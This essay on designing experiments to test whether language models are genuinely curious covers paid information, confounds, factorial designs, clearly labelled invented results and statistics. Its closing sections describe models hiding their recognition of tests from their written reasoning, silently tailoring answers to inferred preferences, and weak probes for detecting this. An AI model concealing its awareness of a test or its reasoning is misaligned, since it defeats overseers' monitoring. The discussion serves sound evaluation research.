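The coin balances show that the models didn't always pay to enter their favourite rooms. Opus 4 read four letters on its favourite topics in one session but finished with 198 of its 200 coins, so it can't have paid 20 coins to enter any room. Sonnet 3.7 finished two sessions with 188 coins, so it can't have paid to enter its favourite room in either. The number of paid entries would be a better measure of what the models were willing to give up.

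It is also unclear whether spending coins was a sacrifice. Tagliabue and Dung didn't tell the models what the coins were for, and Opus 4 had an average of about 154 left in the eight sessions with a recorded balance. The models did seem to care about coins when they could collect them. Sonnet 3.7 kept leaving and re-entering the criticism room, earning an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. A future experiment could make models earn their coins first, so that paying might feel less like spending a gift.

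### Interest, helpfulness or following the script

Even a clear willingness to pay wouldn't show that the Claude models were curious about the letters. Each letter was a message from a user to an assistant, and the model replied to it. A model might enter a room because the topic interested it, because someone there seemed to need an answer, or because the prompt described it as an agent reading letters and listed "read a letter" among its possible actions.

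Tagliabue and Dung respond to the related worry that the models were trying to please someone. They point out that the letters seemed to come from different users with different interests, and that nothing told the model which room to prefer. This is a fair answer if the worry is that the models were flattering a particular person. Plain helpfulness also poorly explains why Opus 4 preferred philosophical conversation to coding problems, since the coding users had work that needed doing.

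But helpfulness could still explain why the models read letters at all, and their preferred topics may reflect what they find easy to write about. Wang and colleagues found in *AI Revealed Preferences* that models prefer tasks whose ideal answers resemble what they write when left to themselves. Tagliabue and Dung filled the favourite room with topics of that kind. A model could enjoy writing another reply about consciousness without wanting to learn anything from the letter.

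In some sessions, Sonnet 4 repeatedly paid to enter its favourite room and then read nothing. It didn't understand that it could pay once, stay in the room and keep reading. An experimenter who counted only payments would have recorded these sessions as showing strong curiosity.

The experimenter could make this a better test of curiosity by removing the previews and replies, and by truthfully telling the model that the letter writers had already received answers. The model could then still learn something in the rooms, but it could not help anyone by doing so.

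### Charging the user

The most direct test of helpfulness is to change who pays. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard that a helpful agent could follow, which is to ask a user a question only if the answer would improve the agent's decision by enough to justify the user's effort. A model that followed this standard would never spend a user's points on the useless card.

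However, even a curious model might not spend the user's resources, out of consideration. The experimenter therefore also needs to include a blank card, and to charge the model in some conversations and the user in others.

| Type of model | Model pays for the card | Model pays for a blank | User pays for the card | User pays for a blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliging but careful with users' points | Buys | Buys | Declines | Declines |
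| Careless about all points | Buys | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| Curious and considerate | Buys | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Curious but inconsiderate | Buys | Declines | Buys | Declines |

The obliging model and the considerate, curious one both stop buying the card when it would use up the user's points. They differ only in whether they buy a blank card with their own points. Refusing to spend the user's points is therefore a sign of consideration, but only weak evidence about curiosity.

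A model that spends the user's points on a card may just be careless with them. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading agents could predict how much of a budget they would need. The agents were consistently too optimistic, and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of warning the user. More capable agents were only somewhat better at managing budgets.

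The user also shouldn't encourage the purchase. *AI Revealed Preferences* found that models tend to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, even if that answer would help. If a user seems excited about the card, a model with this tendency might buy it to avoid telling them it is a waste of points.

It is harder to make the model itself give something up, because points described as its own may mean nothing to it. *Beyond Mimicry* used outcomes that would directly affect the model, such as reduced computing power, because its researchers thought these would matter more than abstract numbers. But a model with less computing power may also be less useful to its users, so a helpful model could object on their behalf. Giving up the free time that *Beyond Mimicry* offered in one version would be more clearly a loss to the model alone, if the model values free time at all.

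Small changes to a prompt can affect behaviour regardless of their content. In an experiment on coding agents, *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) found that adding any sentence changed the results. The prompts that name the model or the user as the payer should therefore be as similar as possible. A prompt that names no payer should include an irrelevant sentence of the same length as the one naming the payer in the other prompts.

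### Removing anyone who could be helped

Another approach is to remove people from the offer. If a model buys the card to please or help someone, it should buy less often when nobody is there to benefit.

A model's choices can change a lot when a machine replaces a person. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents in which people mostly used AI to exploit others. The copies then played a game in which they could send up to $10 to another player, who might return some of it. When the other player's record showed little money coming back, the copies sent an average of $0.08 to a person, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record controlled the return. A second model, OLMo, also sent more when a device controlled the return, but the difference was smaller.

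A card test could use the same idea. In one version, a person offers to show the card. In the other, an automatic menu lists the same options at the same price, and the model is told that nobody will read its choice. If the model buys much less often from the menu, the person was probably part of the reason it paid. If it buys about as often, a wish to please or help is a less likely explanation, provided the model believes nobody is there.

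The model may not believe this, since somebody must have written the prompt. The experimenter must also avoid giving the model a new reason to explore. The prompt in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) gives agents no external task and lets them do what they want, but it also describes them as designed for continuous exploration, mentions an operator they can message, and tells them they must choose what to explore. An agent that bought a card after reading this prompt could be doing so because it was told to explore.

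### Giving the model another role

If the model pays because it is playing an assistant, its payments should change when it plays someone else. The experimenter could ask it to play a night guard, a bookkeeper or a bus driver, without mentioning curiosity. If it bought the card in most of these roles but still declined the blank, its tendency to pay for the card wouldn't be specific to the assistant role.

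A drop in payment in one role would be harder to interpret. A model playing a bookkeeper may decline to pay because bookkeepers are careful with money. Using many roles would therefore be better than comparing two. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) uses 30 persona descriptions, placing each one before an otherwise unchanged task. With that many, the experimenter could see whether payment falls only in thrifty roles or in every role other than the assistant.

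Asking the model to play someone with no interest in hidden things is useful mainly if it keeps paying. That would suggest that it pays out of habit or because it expects to use the colour. If it stops, we can't tell whether it was only acting curious before or whether the new role made it less curious.

The second possibility is realistic, because Gilg and colleagues found that a persona can change how a model evaluates its options internally, as well as what it writes. The pattern they had identified was stronger for harmless tasks than for harmful ones under the ordinary assistant persona, but this reversed under an evil persona. Even an instruction such as "you adore cheese" strengthened the pattern for tasks about cheese, in line with the model's choices.

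Gilg and colleagues argue that the pattern tracks preference rather than obedience to the persona, because strengthening it could make a model choose a task that went against its persona. They also found that personas partly share the pattern. When they trained their method on the assistant's choices, it predicted the evil persona's choices to some extent, although the two personas' preferences were slightly opposed.

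They found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas. It may therefore be a mistake to look for the model's real attitude to the card by removing its roles. Changing the roles can still show how widely a preference extends, which would help us tell whether the model would pay for information outside the usual chat setting.

### Before and after assistant training

Researchers can sometimes compare a chat model with its base model, the version trained to predict text but not yet trained as an assistant. If the chat model pays and the base model doesn't, assistant training probably created the tendency. The comparison wouldn't show whether that training produced curiosity, helpfulness or a habit of looking.

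The base model also plays roles. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in models' internal activity associated with the assistant persona. When researchers pushed two base models in this direction, the models tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. Assistant training therefore seems to build on characters the model already learned from text. A base model might also buy the card because it is continuing a familiar story about a psychology experiment in which the participant pays.

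Base models are hard to test with an ordinary offer because they haven't learned to follow instructions or take turns. A coin flip partly avoids this problem. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which a user says that heads will give the assistant a harmless task and tails a harmful one, then flips the coin, and the model predicts the result. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the coin as fair, but the trained version gave a higher probability to whichever side led to the harmless task.

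The same bias appeared in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. This is surprising if the assistant is only a role that the model plays in the assistant's turns, because here the model was predicting what the user would write. Assistant training seems to have affected the model's predictions outside those turns too.

An experimenter could adapt this to the card by telling the model that heads will reveal the colour and tails will reveal a blank, then asking it to predict the flip. Half of the prompts should swap the two sides, in case the model simply favours heads. If only the trained model leans towards the colour, it probably acquired that preference in assistant training. The model gives nothing up by predicting a flip, so the experimenter would still need a priced offer to measure how strong the preference is.

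## An experiment that tests the explanations together

Testing one explanation at a time can make all of them look false. Suppose a model buys the card whenever it expects to use the colour or thinks the experimenter wants it to look. If the experimenter removes the later use, the model still buys the card to please the experimenter. If the experimenter instead seems to want the model to save its points, the model still buys the card because the colour may be useful. Each explanation seems to fail its own test, although the two together account for every purchase. The experimenter would discover this only by removing both reasons at once.

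A factorial experiment tries every combination of conditions. The one described here is an illustration, not a study that anyone has run, and its payment rates are invented. In each fresh conversation, the model can pay 2 points to see a face-down card from a deck of ten. Four things vary:

- The prompt gives the chance of a bonus round as 50 per cent or zero. Naming the colour correctly in that round earns 80 points.
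- The prompt truthfully reports that the person running the session expects the model to look, or expects it to save its points.
- The points, including any bonus, belong to the model or to a user.
- The deck has ten red cards, nine red and one black, or five of each. Seeing the card therefore gives 0, 0.47 or 1 bit of information.

This makes 24 combinations. The program swaps red and black in half of the conversations, in case the model favours one colour.

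### Checking that the points matter

Before running the experiment, the experimenter needs to know that the model treats 2 points as worth keeping. The first check is to offer the blank card, which a model that does should decline.

*Beyond Mimicry* illustrates the risk of skipping this check. At the lowest level of each consequence, its prompts described no shutdown or no free time, so the model had no reason to give up points. Yet the paper's fitted curves, which give estimates rather than counts, imply that at this level GPT-4o picked the highest-scoring option only about 10 per cent of the time in both versions, and Claude 3 Opus about 25 per cent of the time in the free-time version. Perhaps the mere mention of shutdown or free time steered the models away from that option. In a card test with the same problem, indifference to points would look like curiosity.

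In the second check, the model can buy useful information at several prices. If it has one guess left and a correct guess earns 10 points, seeing a card from the evenly mixed deck is worth 5 points. A model that maximizes points should buy at 2 or 4 points and decline at 6 or 8. If a correct guess earns 20 points instead, it should buy at any price below 10.

A cut-off that moves in this way is better evidence than a general fall in purchases. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models as shopping agents and found that they responded strongly to price, especially when the products had equal ratings. But saving money is part of a shopper's job, so this sensitivity to price may not extend to a card game.

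The model also has to keep track of its points. Tagliabue and Dung report that Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left, even though the program gave it the balance. Every card prompt should therefore include the current score and the score after paying. The experimenter should run the same checks on points that belong to a user, since a model may be more careful with one kind than the other.

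### What the three decks can separate

The all-red deck tests whether the model buys whatever is on offer. The card is face down and the wording is the same as for the other decks, but the model already knows the card is red. If it pays as often for this card as for one from the evenly mixed deck, it isn't paying to find anything out. An obliging assistant would pay equally often for both, and so would a model that always picks the first option.

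A good subject that knows how researchers measure curiosity could still pass by declining the known card and paying more often as the colours become more evenly mixed. A model that suspects the information has an unstated use could show the same pattern.

However, usefulness falls faster than information. If the imagined use is naming the colour for a fixed reward, seeing a card from the mostly red deck is worth one-fifth as much as seeing one from the even deck, but it gives almost half as many bits. A model that will pay up to 4 points to see a card from the even deck should therefore pay up to 0.8 points for one from the mostly red deck if it is preparing for such a use, or up to about 1.9 if it values bits.

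To measure how much the model values the card, the experimenter could ask for the highest price it would pay, then draw a price at random and sell the card at that price only if it is no higher than the model's limit. The model's best strategy is then to state its true limit. The comparison still depends on what use the model imagines for the card. Under some rules for scoring probability estimates, the usefulness of information is exactly proportional to the number of bits it provides, but curiosity may not be.

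### What each explanation predicts

The table describes a model with only one reason to pay. "Little change" means that the condition shouldn't affect its payment rate much.

| Reason for paying | No later use | Experimenter expects saving | User's points | Colour already known | More uncertain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Little change | Little change | Pays less if considerate | Declines | Pays more |
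| Expected usefulness | Stops | Little change | Little change | Declines | Pays more if a use is possible |
| Guessing what is wanted | Little change | Stops | Little change | Declines if it sees why the card is there | Pays more if it knows that a curious subject would |
| Obliging assistant | Little change | Little change | Pays less | Pays | Little change |
| Learned habit of looking | Little change | Little change | Little change | May pay | Little change |
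| Buying whatever is offered | Little change | Little change | Little change | Pays | Little change |

Several explanations probably apply to a real model at once, so an experimenter should expect results that mix these rows. Habit is the hardest explanation to identify, because it could produce the same rise across the decks as curiosity if training strengthened looking mainly when the answer was uncertain.

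### Reading a set of results

Suppose the model passes the checks on points and the main experiment gives these payment rates:

| Bonus round | Expected choice | Whose points | 0 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | Look | Model's | 8% | 80% | 92% |
| Possible | Save | Model's | 4% | 66% | 84% |
| Possible | Look | User's | 6% | 74% | 88% |
| Possible | Save | User's | 3% | 60% | 80% |
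| Impossible | Look | Model's | 8% | 38% | 52% |
| Impossible | Save | Model's | 4% | 14% | 20% |
| Impossible | Look | User's | 5% | 14% | 20% |
| Impossible | Save | User's | 3% | 6% | 8% |

The model rarely buys a card it already knows, so a tendency to buy whatever is offered and a general wish to oblige can each explain only a small part of the higher rates.

Usefulness clearly affects how often the model pays. When the model spends its own points and the experimenter expects it to look, ruling out the bonus round cuts the payment rate for the evenly mixed deck from 92 to 52 per cent. But a model that acted only to maximise its points and treated the prompt as true would pay far less often than that.

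Much of that remaining payment depends on what the experimenter seems to want. The rate falls from 52 per cent when the experimenter seems to expect payment to 20 per cent when the experimenter seems to expect saving. If both cues work as intended, the rate with no cue lies between these figures.

Charging the user also lowers payment, from 52 to 20 per cent with one cue and from 20 to 8 per cent with the other. A model that wants to see the colour and is considerate about other people's points fits the results better than an obliging assistant does. An obliging assistant would also look after its user's points, but it should have bought the known card with its own.

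The best row for finding curiosity is the one where the colour has no later use, the experimenter expects the model to save, and the points are the model's own. In that row, the model pays in 4, then 14, then 20 per cent of conversations as the colour becomes more uncertain. A cautious comparison is between that 20 per cent and the 8 per cent for the known card when the experimenter expects the model to look. Each figure comes from 400 conversations, so the difference of 12 percentage points has a margin of error of about 5.

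Neither indiscriminate buying nor a wish to please easily explains why this model pays to learn an uncertain colour. The cause could be curiosity, but it could also be a habit triggered by uncertainty or a suspicion that the colour will matter despite what the prompt says. The last rise, from 14 to 20 per cent, is only a little over twice its standard error, so the exact shape of the increase is too uncertain to rely on.

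### Why the separate effects don't add up

The payment can't be divided into fixed shares for each explanation, because the effect of usefulness depends on what other reasons the model has to pay. In the invented results, payment for the evenly mixed deck falls by 84 points, from 92 to 8 per cent, between the most and the least encouraging conditions. Removing the later use accounts for 40 points of that fall if the experimenter does it first, but 72 points if the experimenter has already changed the cue and charged the user.

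Adding effects can even predict an impossible payment rate. When the information has no later use, the expectation of saving lowers the payment rate from 52 to 20 per cent, and so does charging the user. Adding these two falls of 32 points predicts a rate of minus 12 per cent when both apply, but the actual rate is 8 per cent.

Part of the problem is that a rate can't fall below zero. Working with odds avoids this. A rate of 52 per cent means odds of about 1.08 to 1, and a rate of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25 to 1, so each change multiplies the odds by about 0.23. Applying both changes predicts a rate of 5.5 per cent, close enough to 8 per cent for chance to explain the difference. The apparent interaction between the cue and the payer may just reflect this lower limit on rates.

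Measuring effects in odds doesn't remove every interaction, though. Charging the user multiplies the odds of looking by about 0.64 when a bonus round is possible and by 0.23 when it is impossible. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It also makes sense, because a considerate model should be more willing to spend a user's points when the user may gain from it. An experimenter who measured the effect of charging the user only when a bonus round was possible would badly underestimate the effect when it was impossible.

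### How many runs and how many wordings

If a model pays in half of its conversations, the standard error of its payment rate after $N$ independent conversations is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/N}$. With 400 conversations per condition, this is 2.5 percentage points. The standard error is about 3.5 points for the difference between two conditions and 5 points for an interaction, which compares two such differences. Testing all 24 combinations would take 9,600 conversations, which is practical for short prompts.

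These figures apply to one exact prompt and may not hold for a prompt that means the same thing in different words. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* reports an extreme case in which a version of GPT-4o named the same minimum acceptable offer in all 100 runs of a bargaining game. Since the last 99 runs added almost no information, testing a new wording might have been much more informative.

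In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the correctness of the small model Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in 6.6 per cent of repeats of the same question, but in 17.2 per cent of comparisons between different wordings. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) connects this problem to the fixed-effect fallacy, psychologists' term for treating a few examples as if they were the whole range.

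Suppose the true payment rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $W$ wordings, $N$ runs in total and an average rate of $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{W}+\frac{p(1-p)-\sigma^2}{N}}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 10 percentage points and $p$ is 50 per cent, the same 400 runs can give very different precision:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
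| 1 | 400 | 10.3 points |
| 20 | 20 | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 4 | 2.6 points |

An experimenter should use the same set of wordings in all 24 combinations, so a wording that encourages payment everywhere doesn't favour one condition. The analysis should then treat each wording's difference between conditions as one observation, because counting every conversation as independent would exaggerate the precision of the results.

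Varying the wording also guards against a model that reacts to a word without understanding it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that when a prompt conveys a condition only through its framing, a model sensitive to surface features can produce the expected effect without understanding the idea behind it. For example, a model that spends more whenever it reads "bonus" will seem to care about usefulness. Every card prompt should therefore mention the bonus round and change only the number.

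The answer format needs the same treatment. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* found that replacing open answers with a list of options significantly changed the models' choices in 11 of 20 comparisons. It also warns that a list may help a model guess the experiment's purpose. Wang and colleagues found that several models strongly favoured options in one position, even though the models had to do the task they picked. They randomised the order of the options and allowed for the bias in their analysis. A card experiment should do both, and report how often the model refuses or gives an unusable answer.

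### When one control weakens another

Suppose that after a plain statement that the colour is useless, the model still sees an 8 per cent chance that knowing it will later be worth 40 points. Looking is then worth 3.2 points on average, so paying 2 is sensible. A more emphatic statement lowers that chance to 2 per cent, and looking is then worth 0.8 points, less than the model pays. But the emphasis also makes the experiment's purpose more obvious, and the share of copies that think the experimenter wants them to look rises from 40 to 75 per cent. The payment rate might stay the same even though the reason for paying has changed completely.

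Hiding the purpose has the opposite problem. If the prompt describes a study of how well models remember details, the model is less likely to think about curiosity and more likely to expect a question about the card. Cues about what the experimenter expects can also change how useful the colour seems. The model might take it to be important if the experimenter seems to expect looking, or worthless if the experimenter seems to expect saving. Charging a user means the model gives up nothing itself, but it also gives the model somebody it might want to please.

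Experimenters should therefore question separate copies of the model about every combination. If changing the cue also changes the copies' estimates of how likely the colour is to matter, the design hasn't separated the two explanations, even though it formally crosses them.

No wording is likely to remove every conflict, so it helps to choose conditions in which any remaining interference works against the conclusion. Telling the model emphatically that the information is useless, and that it is expected to save, should reduce payment for several reasons. If the model still pays more to learn an uncertain colour than a known one, those reasons can't explain the difference. A refusal would tell us very little, though, because a curious model might also refuse under these conditions.

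### Written reasoning and measurements inside the model

A model's written reasoning may contain a clue such as "they probably want me to look", but the absence of such a clue proves little. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. Some prompts summarised the preference directly, and others left the model to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history.

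Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models less often recorded a decision to tailor the answer when they had to infer the preference. A model usually has to infer an experimenter's hopes too. Gema and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect tailored answers, and it scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer improved its score by at most 0.019.

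Reasoning is more useful for finding faults in the prompt before the experiment begins. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated participants to reason through a draft study and look for conflicting interpretations of its questions. It doesn't rely on that reasoning to explain the final answers. If some copies of the model take "see the card" to mean exchanging it for another, the experimenter needs to rewrite the offer, whatever those copies choose.

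Measuring a model's internal activity could in principle detect a suspicion of being tested that the model never writes down. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model to try this on in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test or the sign in its reasoning. They then tried to use the model's internal activity to predict the sign before it appeared.

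The best versions of three methods had median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 on the same scale from chance to perfect. Donnelly and colleagues call this an easy setting in several respects, because the model relied on conspicuous clues and the sign itself partly revealed the model's awareness. Someone running the card experiment who used these methods to discard suspicious conversations would miss many of them and discard many others by mistake.

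Such measurements also depend on wording. A common method compares internal activity on prompts that announce a test with activity on prompts that don't, then uses the difference as a detector. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built 36 detectors by changing only how the prompts described the situation. Differences between the four models tested accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variation in the detectors' scores. Adding wordings made comparisons between models considerably more reliable, while adding test questions barely helped.

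Changing a model's internal activity may be more informative than reading it. On one set of prompts, Donnelly and colleagues' model produced the section sign 11.7 per cent of the time. Pushing its activity towards a pattern associated with tests raised this to 56.4 per cent, and pushing it away cut it to 0.2 per cent. When used as a detector on the same prompts, the pattern did no better than chance. An experimenter could push a model away from such a pattern during the card offer. If the model then stopped paying for the useless colour but kept paying for useful ones, its earlier payments for the useless colour probably depended on recognising a test.
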